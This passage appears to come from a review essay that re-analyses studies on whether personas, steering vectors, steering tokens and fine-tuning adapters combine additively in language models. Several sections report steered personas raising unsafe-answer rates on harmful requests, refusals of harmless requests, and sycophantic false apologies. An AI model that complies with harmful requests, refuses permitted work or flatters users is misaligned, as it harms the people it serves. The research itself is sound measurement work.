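*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) crossed three output formats (free, JSON or XML) with three personas (none, developer or senior expert) and three levels of urgency. Five older OpenAI models each attempted 164 programming problems once under each of the 27 combinations. The outcome was the share of solutions that passed every test.

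The paper's "three-way interaction" measures the total departure from additivity, so it includes the pairwise interactions. Across the eight combinations with all three additions, it averaged −7.6 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini, −4.2 in GPT-4o, +1.7 in GPT-4.1-mini and +1.3 in GPT-4.1. The negative values are below-additive in the terms used so far, although the paper calls them "super-additive degradation".

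"Degradation" is also misleading, because it is measured against the additive prediction rather than the plain prompt. In the most extreme case, JSON alone raised GPT-4o-mini's pass rate by 5.5 points and moderate urgency alone raised it by 8.5, while the expert persona alone lowered it by 2.4. The combined prompt's pass rate was 73.2%, 12.2 points below the additive prediction of 85.4%. But the plain prompt's pass rate was 73.8%, so GPT-4o-mini solved only one problem fewer with the combined prompt. Across all eight combinations, its pass rate with all three additions averaged 78.4%, so the additions helped on average, but by less than the sum of their separate effects.

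The published averages are enough to split up GPT-4o-mini's −7.6 points:

| Part of the departure | Average size |
|---|---|
| **Format and urgency** | −10.0 points |
| **Format and persona** | +1.3 points |
| **Persona and urgency** | +1.0 points |
| **True three-way interaction** | about 0 |

Nearly all of the interaction is between format and urgency, and the persona hardly matters. All eight published departures from additivity are calculated using the plain-prompt cell, so a chance error in that cell would shift them all. Such an error can't explain the interaction between format and urgency, because the interaction is also about −10 points in the cells with a persona, where the calculation doesn't use the plain prompt.

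Jadhav and colleagues tested whether pairs of cells differed significantly, but did not test the interaction. In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini solved 22 problems with extreme urgency alone that it failed with the worst triple combination, and failed 6 that it solved with the combination. If other pairs of cells differ about as much, the standard error of a single two-way interaction is 4 to 5 points. The small averages for the GPT-4.1 models are therefore weak evidence of additivity. These models also solved almost 90% of the problems with the plain prompt, which left little room for gains.

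The paper excluded the fifth model, o3-mini, from the interaction analysis. It scored 59.8% with the plain prompt and at least 77% in every other cell. Each addition alone raised the score by 20 to 30 points, so the three gains could not add up without exceeding 100%.

### Shapley values and pairs of adjectives

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players, to measure the influence of adjectives in a prompt. To apply the method to traits, an experimenter would add them to the prompt one at a time in every possible order and average how much the response changes when trait A is added.

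In the running example, A's Shapley value is 22.5 points, the average of its two simple effects, which is also its main effect. Shapley values sum to the joint effect for any number of traits, so you can't tell from them alone whether the traits add up or interact.

A conditional Shapley value for trait A keeps trait B on throughout and uses the response with B alone as the baseline. In the example, the response is 55 points with both traits and 30 with B alone, so A's conditional value is 25 points. This is 2.5 points more than its ordinary Shapley value of 22.5, and the difference is half the interaction between A and B. With more than two traits, the difference also includes smaller shares of any higher-order interactions that involve both A and B.

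Malmqvist first screened 100 common adjectives on five models, using 285 multiple-choice questions and scoring each answer as right or wrong. To study interactions, Malmqvist then took each model's five most influential adjectives, fixed each one in turn and sampled 100 combinations of the others per question, for a total of 142,500 answers per model. But five adjectives have only 32 combinations, so a full factorial would have needed 9,120 answers per model, and could have repeated every combination 15 times within the same total. It would also have measured every interaction directly.

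The paper states that adjectives amplify, dampen or even reverse each other's effects in larger models such as GPT-4o-mini, but it reports no conditional values. Its evidence is a chart of correlations, which shows, for example, that "academic" tends to help o3 on questions where "active" hurts it. Two adjectives' effects can be correlated in this way and still add up exactly on every question, so the correlations don't support the claim.

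### Two personality traits, prompted and steered

The most useful data on pairs of traits come from *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 25 Big Five personas. Ten have a single high or low trait, most of the others combine two or more, and one is neutral. The researchers measured the share of answers to about 380 harmful requests that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. They set the personas by system prompt and by steering. For steering, they added together one vector for each trait in the persona.

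For Llama-3.1-8B, the appendix gives all four cells for three pairs of traits under both methods. The first pair is high conscientiousness and high agreeableness:

| Traits (first, second) | Method | Neutral | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High conscientiousness, high agreeableness** | Prompt | 3.3% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 3.7% | −1.1 |
| | Steering | 3.8% | 77.2% | 72.3% | 81.8% | −63.9 |
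| **Low conscientiousness, low agreeableness** | Prompt | 3.3% | 41.4% | 11.3% | 19.7% | −29.7 |
| | Steering | 3.8% | 29.5% | 45.3% | 73.0% | +2.0 |
| **Low conscientiousness, high neuroticism** | Prompt | 3.3% | 41.4% | 31.3% | 39.2% | −30.2 |
| | Steering | 3.8% | 29.5% | 8.7% | 73.8% | +39.4 |

The conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when prompted and the least safe of all 24 personas when steered. This reversal, which the paper calls the "prosocial persona paradox", comes mostly from the individual traits rather than their combination. Each trait alone goes from about 3–5% when prompted to more than 70% when steered, and adding agreeableness to conscientiousness raises the steered rate by only 4.6 percentage points.

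With prompting, this pair's interaction is too small to distinguish from zero, given its standard error of about 2 points. With steering, adding the traits' separate effects predicts a rate of 146%, so even the maximum possible rate of 100% would have given an interaction of −46 points. The observed rate is also lower than two predictions that cannot exceed 100%: 99.6% from adding log-odds and 93% from treating the traits as independent causes.

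Low conscientiousness and high neuroticism show the opposite. In the same model and on the same requests, steering both traits gives a rate of 73.8%, above the 33% to 68% predicted by the four rules from the section on scales, while prompting for both gives a rate far below the additive prediction.

To check the paradox, Li and colleagues repeated the steering at five strengths, from 0.25 to 2. At every strength, the conscientious and agreeable persona gave unsafe answers at least as often as the low-conscientiousness persona, which was the most dangerous when prompted. They also had a judge rate how strongly 1,400 harmless answers expressed the personas. A steering strength of 1, which the main experiment used, came closest overall to matching the prompts. They inspected the conscientious and agreeable persona's unsafe answers at that strength and found them coherent. These checks make it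 unlikely that the reversal comes from one badly chosen strength, from steering that expressed the personality much more strongly than prompting did, or from incoherent answers.

The results don't rule out a general effect of disturbing the model. Steering towards high agreeableness gave an unsafe rate of 72.3%, but steering towards low agreeableness also raised the rate, to 45.3%. For high and low conscientiousness, the rates were 77.2% and 29.5%. If only the direction mattered, opposite vectors should not both increase the unsafe rate so much. Part of the increase may therefore come from adding any vector of that length, which would make the traits' combined effect look less than additive. The controls did not include random vectors of the same length, which would have measured this general effect.

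The steering results also differ between models. In Gemma-3-27B, every steered persona had a rate between 9.5% and 11.7%, so there were hardly any effects to combine. In Qwen3.5-9B, conscientiousness alone gave 3.5%, agreeableness alone 8.0% and both together 23.5%. The paper doesn't give a steered neutral rate for this model, but that rate can't be negative, so the interaction is at least 23.5 − 3.5 − 8.0 = +12 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction for the same pair was −63.9 points. Steering also made the persona combining both traits the least safe on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, with an unsafe rate of 60.0% against 28.8% for the neutral persona. That test left out high conscientiousness alone, so it can't show an interaction.

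### Which interactions recur across models?

When Li and colleagues set the personas by prompt, all three pairs were below-additive in all four models. The interactions, in percentage points, are:

| Traits | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High conscientiousness, high agreeableness** | −1.1 | −3.3 | −7.6 | −7.5 |
| **Low conscientiousness, low agreeableness** | −29.7 | −10.1 | −32.1 | −44.0 |
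| **Low conscientiousness, high neuroticism** | −30.2 | −17.0 | −30.2 | −39.2 |

For the last two pairs, the interaction is larger than either main effect in every model except Gemma, where low conscientiousness has the larger effect. In all twelve cases, the rate with both traits is between the two single-trait rates or within 1.5 points of that range. Averaging the two single-trait rates would have predicted these combinations better than adding the effects.

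The wording of the prompts may explain this. The published single-trait prompts list six adjectives, such as "sympathetic, kind, warm, cooperative, trusting, generous". The prompt for high conscientiousness and high agreeableness has only three for each trait. If the other combined prompts follow the same template, each trait gets half its usual number of adjectives, and we would expect an average. The neutral prompt also describes "a helpful AI assistant", while the single-trait prompts describe a person. That difference could explain the small interactions in the first row, but probably not those of 30 points or more.

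Evidence on single traits also suggests that results from one model poorly predict results from another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured the effects of 57 persona attributes, one at a time, in seven pairs, each consisting of a small model before and after further training. They used the pattern of how training changed each attribute's effect in one pair to predict the changes in another. In 40 of 42 such transfers, this pattern predicted less accurately than multiplying every effect by the same number, even after it was rescaled to fit the new pair. Malmqvist found almost no relation between the rankings of influential adjectives in models from different developers. An interaction is a difference between such effects, so it is unlikely to generalize any better.

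None of these studies tested a combination of traits in several wordings, so even their largest interactions may depend on the particular sentences used. Wording can greatly change the effect of even a single trait. In Malmqvist's experiment, the word "sarcastic" lowered Llama-3-70b's accuracy by 7 points when the instruction came before the question, 26 points when it came after, and 14 points when the prompt asked for a sarcastic expert.

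## What have steering experiments found?

In the largest study of steered pairs, Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits, which include sarcasm, optimism, sycophancy and the Big Five. They added both vectors at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, each at strength 2.5, and had the judge score both traits from 0 to 100. They then compared each trait's score with its score when steered alone:

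| Label | Rule | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Constructive** | Both traits score at least 50, and neither has lost more than 20 points | 64 |
| **Dominant** | One trait scores at least 50, and the other has lost more than 20 points | 67 |
| **Destructive** | Both traits have lost more than 20 points | 40 |

As written, these labels overlap and don't cover every case. If two traits both fall from 90 to 60, the pair is both dominant and destructive. If one trait falls from 55 to 45 and the other stays at 80, no label fits. The published averages also fit the rule badly. The two scores of a constructive pair must total at least 100, and the 64 constructive pairs average 106.1. Three of them average 171.5, so the other 61 average 102.9, and almost all of those would have to be close to the minimum. Zeng and colleagues may have sorted the pairs by a somewhat different rule.

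The main finding is that the outcome of steering depends on what the model does by default. Three of the 19 traits are "natural", meaning the unsteered model already scores at least 70 and steering adds at most 10 points on average. The other 16 are "steerable", meaning they start lower and rise by at least 10 points.

| Traits in the pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
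| **Two natural** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **One natural, one steerable** | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| **Two steerable** | 35 | 45 | 40 |

All 40 destructive pairs joined two steerable traits. Zeng and colleagues describe natural traits as anchors that keep a combination from collapsing.

The definitions produce part of this pattern. Much of a steerable trait's score comes from its vector, so the trait has a large gain to lose. A natural trait gains little from its vector, so its score must fall well below its unsteered level to lose 20 points. The evidence is also narrower than the 171 pairs suggest, because the 51 pairs with a natural trait all draw on the same three natural traits.

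### What does a 20-point loss measure?

An interaction takes all four cells, but the labels use only two of them: trait A's score with A's vector alone and its score with both vectors. The difference between them is the effect of adding B's vector while A's is on, and it has two parts:

joint score − score with A's vector alone = crosstalk from B + interaction

Crosstalk here means B's effect on A's score with A's vector off. These invented scores for trait A show how far the two parts can diverge:

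| Traits A and B | Neither vector | A's vector | B's vector | Both | Change used for the label | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opposites** | 40 | 80 | 15 | 55 | −25 | 0 |
| **Similar** | 20 | 80 | 60 | 85 | +5 | −35 |
| **Unrelated** | 20 | 80 | 20 | 50 | −30 | −30 |

The opposite traits add exactly, because B's vector lowers A's score by 25 points whether or not A's vector is on. The pair is still labeled destructive if B's score falls by as much. The similar traits are strongly below-additive but can still be labeled constructive. This happens because the change used for the label equals the interaction only when there is no crosstalk.

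Zeng and colleagues don't report any trait's score under another trait's vector, so nobody can calculate the interactions from their results. In total, 19 × 18 = 342 scores are missing, as many as the joint scores they collected. Crosstalk could easily be large enough to matter. When Bhandari and colleagues steered one Big Five trait up and then down, another trait often moved by about 3 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If steering up and steering down each cause half of that movement, one vector can shift another trait by more than a third of the scale, well over the 20 points in the rule. However, Bhandari and colleagues used different models from Zeng and colleagues.

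For some pairs, the direction of the crosstalk can be guessed. The paper's examples of destructive pairs are evil with sarcastic, angry with evil, and evil with sycophantic. An anger vector alone seems unlikely to make answers less evil. If it doesn't, a loss of more than 20 points means the interaction is below −20 points. Some of the 40 destructive pairs are therefore probably below-additive, though the cause may be too much steering rather than a conflict between the traits.

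### One strength, at the top of the range

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that trait expression rises and then falls as steering strength increases. A second vector can push the model past the peak if it points partly in the same direction as the first. Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Zeng and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.24 for destructive pairs, 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant pairs. If two vectors are equally long and have a similarity of 0.24, adding the second raises the push along the first by 24%, from a strength of 2.5 to 3.1, which is beyond the range in which Zeng and colleagues tested single traits.

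Repeating the pairs at half strength or scoring their coherence would show whether the losses come from too much steering. The paper doesn't report coherence scores for the pairs, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use random vectors of matching length either.

Strong steering also brings scores close to the ceiling, which can hide an above-additive pair. The labels don't distinguish such pairs anyway, because any pair that keeps its scores is labeled constructive.

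The comparison score, which the paper calls the trait's "single-trait maximum", may also be slightly too high. If it is the best score over several layers and strengths, choosing the best setting raises it, while the joint score comes from one fixed setting. Some of the 20 points could then be lost without any effect from the second vector. Each pair also has only one result, with no estimate of its uncertainty, so pairs near the threshold could easily have received a different label.

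### Vectors at separate layers

Using one layer for every trait is convenient, but it may not suit them all. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) chose the layer and strength for each vector by testing that vector alone. It used two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and three kinds of vector: one that changes the language of the answer, one that shortens it and one that makes refusals less likely. The paper reports that in earlier work, adding several vectors at one layer had largely failed, while adding two at different layers had worked in a small test.

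In all four models, steering with the language and refusal-related vectors together scored higher on average than a prompt that asked for the same two things. Combining the language and conciseness vectors generally scored lower than prompting, and the results varied more between languages. Combining all three vectors scored higher than prompting in every model, but the results varied the most.

These comparisons show which method works better, not whether the vectors interact. Prompting is also a weak baseline when one aim is fewer refusals, because the prompted models often refused. The study doesn't show that using separate layers caused the success, because Kang and colleagues didn't test the same pairs at a shared layer. The conciseness and refusal vectors share a layer in all four models, but the study did not include that pair.

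Interactions are hard to identify in their results because each score is a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to its lowest component. Suppose that steering the language alone gives 0.9 for language and 0.9 for relevance, for a score of 0.9. If adding the conciseness vector leaves both unchanged and gives 0.5 for conciseness, the score falls to 0.71 even though neither vector interfered with the other.

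The conciseness score is also affected by language. It measures how much shorter an answer is than an English baseline answer, counted in tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and some languages need more tokens than English for the same content. If an answer takes twice as many tokens in Korean and the conciseness vector halves its length, it is as long as the baseline and scores zero. This crosstalk from the language vector to the length measure may explain part of the weaker result for language and conciseness.

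### A pair with all four cells

*PERSONA* reports all four cells for one pair of vectors, inventive and nervous, each at strength 1 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The judge scored both traits and carelessness, which neither vector was meant to change.

| Score | Neither | Inventive vector | Nervous vector | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inventive** | 63.3 | 88.4 | 63.1 | 87.9 | −0.3 |
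| **Nervous** | 13.0 | 12.8 | 45.6 | 44.8 | −0.6 |
| **Careless** | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |

The two vectors add almost perfectly. The last row shows crosstalk without interaction, since the nervous vector raises carelessness by 7.7 points whether or not the inventive vector is on. The scores could have gone higher, because the nervous vector alone reaches 96.8 at strength 2. But this is one pair at one strength, and the researchers chose the pair because its vectors are nearly at right angles. The steered pairs in *Persona Non Grata*, including the persona that was safe when prompted and unsafe when steered, had interactions from −64 to +39 points.

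A larger experiment in *PERSONA* combined the outgoing vector with the compassionate vector at four strengths. The paper calls the design factorial, but the outgoing vector was on in every run. Another table in the paper gives the compassion scores without it, and putting the two together completes the design:

| Strength of the compassionate vector | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compassion score, outgoing vector off** | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
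| **Compassion score, outgoing vector on** | 85.3 | 91.0 | 96.2 | 98.4 |

Going from 0 to +1 adds 5.1 points with the outgoing vector off and 5.2 with it on, so the vectors look additive. Going from 0 to −1 removes 19.0 points with the outgoing vector off but only 5.7 with it on, an interaction of 13.3 points. The unsteered model already scores 91, which leaves plenty of room for an interaction to appear when steering downward but almost none when steering upward.

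The two rows come from separate runs, and only the second has confidence intervals, of about ±1 point. A 13-point difference is hard to attribute to noise, but an unreported difference between the runs could have caused it. The paper concludes that the two vectors are causally independent, mainly because the outgoing score stayed between 84.2 and 86.1 at all four strengths. This is evidence that the compassionate vector has little effect on outgoingness, but it does not show whether the outgoing vector changes the effect of the compassionate one.

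*PERSONA* also had a model set the strengths of up to five trait vectors for each turn of a conversation. A judge preferred the steered answers to unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. Combining vectors can apparently be useful whether or not their effects add.

### Training each vector on steered activations

Steering vectors built separately may fail when combined because each one comes from an unsteered model. In *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by building the vectors in sequence. They trained a simple classifier to tell high from low extraversion in the activations of Llama-3-8B and used its weights as the first steering vector. For the next trait, they trained the classifier on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the first vector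 had shifted by random amounts. They trained each later vector in the same way, using shifts from all the earlier vectors.

They then steered towards high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness at once. A judge scored the traits from 1 to 5.

| Method | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| **Vectors trained separately** | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
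| **Vectors trained in sequence** | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |

Separately trained vectors barely moved the traits and almost tripled the perplexity, while sequential training moved all three traits by 0.7 to 1.4 points. (Elsewhere the paper gives different shifts for the same target, such as +2.26 for neuroticism, without explaining the discrepancy.)

The table has no scores for each vector alone at these strengths, so the interactions can't be calculated. Even the rise in perplexity may not be an interaction. Hoppe and colleagues allowed a single vector to raise perplexity by up to 50%. Three such increases multiply to a factor of 3.4, which would take perplexity from 9.95 to about 34, more than the observed 27.

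Changing the signs and strengths of the same sequential vectors produced two other profiles. The "sociable" profile raised extraversion by 0.65 and lowered openness by 1.20 and conscientiousness by 1.03. The "pessimistic" profile raised neuroticism by 0.63 and lowered openness by 0.90 and conscientiousness by 0.77. Traits that weren't targeted moved by at most 0.11, so there was little crosstalk. Openness and conscientiousness each fell about 0.3 points less in the pessimistic profile than in the sociable one, which could indicate an interaction if the steering strengths were the same. But the unsteered model's neuroticism score is 2.88 in one of the paper's tables and 2.62 in another, so differences of this size may be noise.

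All these scores come from answers of fewer than 15 words to questionnaire items such as "is talkative". They measure how the steered model describes itself, which may differ from how it behaves in longer conversations.

### Learned steering tokens

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, steered models through the input instead of the activations. They trained one artificial token for each of 15 behaviours, so that adding the token to a prompt has the same effect as a written instruction. They then trained another token that goes between two behaviour tokens to make the model combine the behaviours. They trained this token on pairs drawn from 11 of the behaviours, and tested it on pairs that included any of the other four and on sets of three.

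A program can check each behaviour, such as answering in Spanish, using 50 to 70 words or writing in capitals. An answer counts as correct only if it satisfies every requirement. The researchers tested each combination on 1,000 prompts and averaged the results over all orders of the tokens. By this measure, the tokens did better than written instructions, steering vectors and merged adapters, and using tokens and instructions together did better still. The combining token was essential to the result, which suggests that placing two learned behaviours side by side is not enough to combine them.

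Joint accuracy falls as requirements are added, even if they don't interact. If a model satisfies each of three requirements 90% of the time, independently of the others, it satisfies two together 81% of the time and all three 73%. To find an interaction, Radevski and colleagues would have to check whether the model follows the length rule less often when it also has to write in Spanish. Some requirements also conflict whatever the steering method. For example, German capitalises all nouns, which conflicts with the rules for title case.

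### Why adding vectors need not add behaviours

Although two steering vectors add exactly at their layer, the later layers may not respond additively. Let f(h) be the response that the later layers produce from activations h, and let a and b be the two vectors, already multiplied by their strengths. The interaction is

f(h + a + b) − f(h + a) − f(h + b) + f(h) ≈ aᵀHb

H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, which describes the curvature of the response as the activations change. The approximation is good for small vectors and exact if f is quadratic.

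The angle between a and b doesn't appear in this formula. For example, suppose a tiny network has two activations that both start at 1, and its response is their product. If a raises one activation by 1 and b raises the other by 1, the response is 2 with either vector and 4 with both, so the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, although the vectors are perpendicular. If the vectors are identical and both raise the *same* activation by 1, the response is 2 with either and 3 with both, so the interaction is zero. The angle would determine the interaction only if the response curved equally in every direction.

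Rescaling is one source of such curvature in real networks. In Llama and Qwen models, each layer rescales the activations to a fixed size before using them. Suppose the activations and both vectors all have length 10 and are at right angles to each other. With one vector added, the total length is 14.1, and the vector's length is 10/14.1 = 0.71 of the total. With both added, the total length is 17.3, and each vector's length is 0.58 of it. Adding the second vector therefore weakens the first by 18%, even though the two don't overlap.

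A trait's direction can also change with the persona the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that vectors for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed when extracted under different personas, and that these differences corresponded to differences in behaviour under steering. If steering changes the persona in a similar way, a vector extracted from the ordinary assistant may fit less well once another vector is applied. Sequential training is meant to solve this problem.

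### Does the angle between two vectors predict an interaction?

Researchers can calculate the angle between two steering vectors without generating any text. If the angle predicted which traits add up, they could skip most of the joint tests. They can also orthogonalise the vectors (set them at right angles).

Bhandari and colleagues orthogonalised the five Big Five vectors in two models and steered with one at a time. These are averages over the five vectors, in points on the judge's scale, between steering up and steering down:

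| | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, right angles | Mistral-8B, original | Mistral-8B, right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect on the intended trait** | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| **Largest effect on another trait** | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Removing all the overlap reduced the largest side effect by only 7% in Llama and 15% in Mistral, and it also made the output less fluent. One of the other methods, which removes the overlap from each vector in turn, reversed two effects in Llama, so that steering towards conscientiousness lowered it by 3 points. At least one vector had ended up pointing in exactly the opposite direction, which looks like a sign error in the calculation.

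*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a 2025 workshop paper, also found that orthogonalising vectors hardly changed behaviour. It measured overlap by effective rank, the share of the possible independent directions that a set of vectors uses. The Big Five vectors reached 97% to 99%, so orthogonalising them changes them very little and should hardly affect behaviour. The result is more informative for the paper's less systematic collection of traits, which reached only 85%.

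The workshop paper attributes the near-independence of the Big Five vectors to the design of the Big Five. But Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, found that the trait vectors share a small number of directions. *PERSONA* describes its Big Five vectors as approximately orthogonal, but reports similarities of 0.75 between calm and dependable and 0.64 between outgoing and careless. The overlap evidently depends on how researchers extract the vectors as well as on the list of traits.

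These results show that crosstalk can occur even between perpendicular vectors, but they don't show whether the traits interact. Evidence on joint steering is scarcer. Hoppe and colleagues applied several separately trained vectors at once, with and without orthogonalising them. Perplexity was 17.15 with orthogonalising and 17.10 without it. At a higher strength, both versions exceeded 83, while vectors trained sequentially stayed at 18.65. Sequential training also made the vectors more nearly perpendicular, but orthogonalising alone didn't reduce perplexity, so the benefit probably comes from training on shifted activations.

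The cosine similarities in Zeng and colleagues' study don't give a simple rule either. The dominant pairs have the average similarity closest to zero, but the constructive pairs should if right angles made traits combine well. An average near zero can also come from a mix of strongly positive and strongly negative similarities, and the paper doesn't report the spread. Zeng and colleagues call cosine similarity useful but insufficient.

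Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be nearly orthogonal to be combined. The language and refusal-related vectors were almost exactly orthogonal and combined well, while the language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly and combined less consistently. In one Qwen model, adding the refusal-related vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with it. Kang and colleagues call this preliminary support.

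This support is weak. Nearly all the similarities are close to zero, so there is little variation that could explain the results. Even two random vectors with 4,096 components, as in Llama-3.1-8B, typically have a similarity within 0.03 of zero. The overlap between language and conciseness also appears mainly in late layers, whereas Kang and colleagues add the language vector in an early layer and the conciseness vector in a middle one. Token counts could also explain both halves of the pattern, since the overlap is larger for languages that need more tokens, and the conciseness measure penalises those languages.

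Radevski and colleagues, who steer models through input tokens, trained their combining token to be perpendicular to the behaviour tokens. They report that this was critical for combinations not seen in training. The constraint keeps the combining token from becoming a copy of a behaviour token, but it doesn't make the behaviour tokens perpendicular to each other.

*PERSONA* provides the only direct test of whether the angle between two trait vectors affects how they interact. Its inventive and nervous vectors were nearly perpendicular, and their interactions were below one point. The paper does not report all four cells (neither vector, each alone, and both together) for any pair of strongly overlapping vectors, so there is nothing to compare this result with.

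## What have fine-tuning experiments found?

An experimenter can fine-tune a model to have two traits by training a separate adapter for each trait and adding the weight changes together, or by training one model on data for both traits. The resulting models can behave differently, so the traits may add up under one method but not the other.

### Adding weight changes

Let θ₀ be a model's original weights and θ_A its weights after fine-tuning on trait A. The difference, τ_A = θ_A − θ₀, is called a task vector. In task arithmetic, a method from Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, the experimenter scales task vectors and adds them to the original weights:

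θ = θ₀ + ατ_A + βτ_B

*Personality Vector* (2025) subtracts a model's original weights from its weights after training on Big Five personality traits, then adds scaled copies of the difference to other models.

The result of combining two LoRA adapters depends on whether the experimenter adds their full weight changes or the small matrices that make them up. Each adapter stores its weight change as the product of two small matrices, P and Q. The correct sum for adapters A and B is P_A Q_A + P_B Q_B. Adding the small matrices first gives (P_A + P_B)(Q_A + Q_B), which contains two extra products, P_A Q_B and P_B Q_A. These could produce an interaction unrelated to the traits.

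Researchers first used task arithmetic mostly for tasks with separate inputs, such as recognising road signs and recognising handwritten digits. The ideal for such tasks is weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs. If f is the output and x is an input from task A, then

f(x; θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) = f(x; θ₀ + τ_A)

and the same holds for B with the roles swapped.

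Weight disentanglement is stricter than additivity. Additivity only requires τ_B to have the same effect with and without τ_A, while disentanglement also requires the two task vectors to affect responses to different prompts. In the running example, eagerness to please and overconfidence affect the same answers, so the weights would not be disentangled even if the rate with both were exactly 50%, as additivity predicts. For small weight changes, the interaction is approximately τ_AᵀHτ_B, the same formula as for two steering vectors, except that H is now the curvature of the response with respect to the weights. If the response were a linear function of the weights, H would be zero and all traits would add up, though there could still be crosstalk.

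### Ten adapters for the Big Five

*Persona Cartography* trained two adapters for each Big Five trait, one to raise it and one to lower it. For each adapter, a teacher model wrote pairs of answers from a short description of the trait, and the model in training learned to prefer the answer that showed it. The model then trained on its own reflections and conversations in that character. The study covers six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, but most of the detailed tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

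One test combined an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion. With both adapters, the conscientiousness score was close to what it was with the first alone, and the extraversion score was close to what it was with the second alone. The other three traits were harder to predict. The study concludes that adapters combine "approximately additively".

Comparing the joint score with one adapter's score measures crosstalk plus interaction, as in Zeng and colleagues' study of steered pairs, so similar scores don't prove that the effects add up. The researchers scored all five traits under each adapter and under both, so their data can be used to estimate this pair's interaction on each trait. The three untargeted traits deserve as much attention as the two targeted ones, because a developer is less likely to check them.

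Combining adapters changes the model more than using one alone, as with steering vectors. The ten adapters' weight changes have roughly the same norm. When the researchers added five adapters at random strengths to Llama, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, usually held up until the strengths summed to about 2, which two adapters at full strength reach. Beyond that, accuracy was much more likely to fall. Larger models seemed to tolerate higher totals.

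Another test combined higher agreeableness with higher conscientiousness. The researchers measured how often Llama complied with harmful requests designed to get past its safeguards, and how often it refused harmless ones. Raising agreeableness alone reduced harmful compliance but made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Raising conscientiousness alone had little effect on either rate. Together, the two adapters reduced harmful compliance with hardly any increase in refusals of harmless requests.

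This result may reflect an interaction, or only a weaker agreeableness adapter. If agreeableness increases unnecessary refusals, conscientiousness barely changes them, and the effects add up, the combination should also refuse too often. But the researchers scaled down the adapters when they combined them, which could reduce refusals without any interaction. A fair test would compare the combination with the agreeableness adapter alone at the same scale.

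The result also contrasts with the steering experiment in *Persona Non Grata*, where vectors for the same two traits made Llama-3.1-8B give unsafe answers to most harmful requests. The agreeable and conscientious model was relatively safe with adapters, as it was with prompts, although the two studies used different requests.

### A control adapter that changed behaviour

The researchers also trained a control adapter in the same way, from a description that told the model not to vary on any Big Five trait. When a user wrongly objected to an answer, Llama sometimes apologised for a mistake it had not made. The control adapter changed the rate of these apologies almost as much as the adapter for higher agreeableness did.

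Much of the agreeableness adapter's effect on apologies may therefore come from the training procedure. This is the shift c from the section on false interactions.

A pair of opposite adapters gives another estimate of the shift. Suppose the trait contributes +a in the adapter that raises it and −a in the adapter that lowers it, and the shift contributes c in both. Their effects are a + c and −a + c, which average c. Subtracting the raising adapter from the model's weights should have the effect −a − c, so it matches the lowering adapter only if c is small. In Gemma-3-27B, subtracting the adapter for higher neuroticism and adding the one for lower neuroticism had similar effects on how frustrated the model sounded when it faced an impossible problem, so the shift was probably small compared with the effect of neuroticism. However, the control adapter was not completely neutral in this test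 either.

The weights contain signs of a shared shift. The researchers calculated principal components for the ten adapters and the unmodified model. On each of the four largest components, the raising and lowering adapters for a trait were on opposite sides of the unmodified model. The smallest component separated the unmodified model from all ten adapters. But when the researchers moved the adapters along this component to improve them, the adapters lost their effect on the traits, so the shared part is not easy to subtract. Putting control adapters in the empty places of the design is safer.

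### Why training on both datasets is different

Suppose a weight starts at 0 and training on either of two datasets raises it to 1. If an adapter is trained separately on each dataset, each adapter adds 1, so adding both sets the weight to 2. Training one model on both datasets sets it to 1. Adding adapters can therefore overshoot the value that joint training reaches.

The result of joint training also depends on how the experimenter combines the data. If half the training answers are eager to please and the other half are overconfident, no answer shows both traits. A model that imitates this mixture will show one trait or the other in each answer. In the running example, it would endorse false claims 30% of the time, the average of the two single-trait rates, which is an interaction of −20 points. Training on answers that each show both traits could give a very different result.

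The interaction in a jointly trained model has two parts:

joint training − additive prediction = (summed adapters − additive prediction) + (joint training − summed adapters)

The first part shows whether the separate weight changes add up in behaviour, and the second shows what joint training changes.

### Bad advice from four fields

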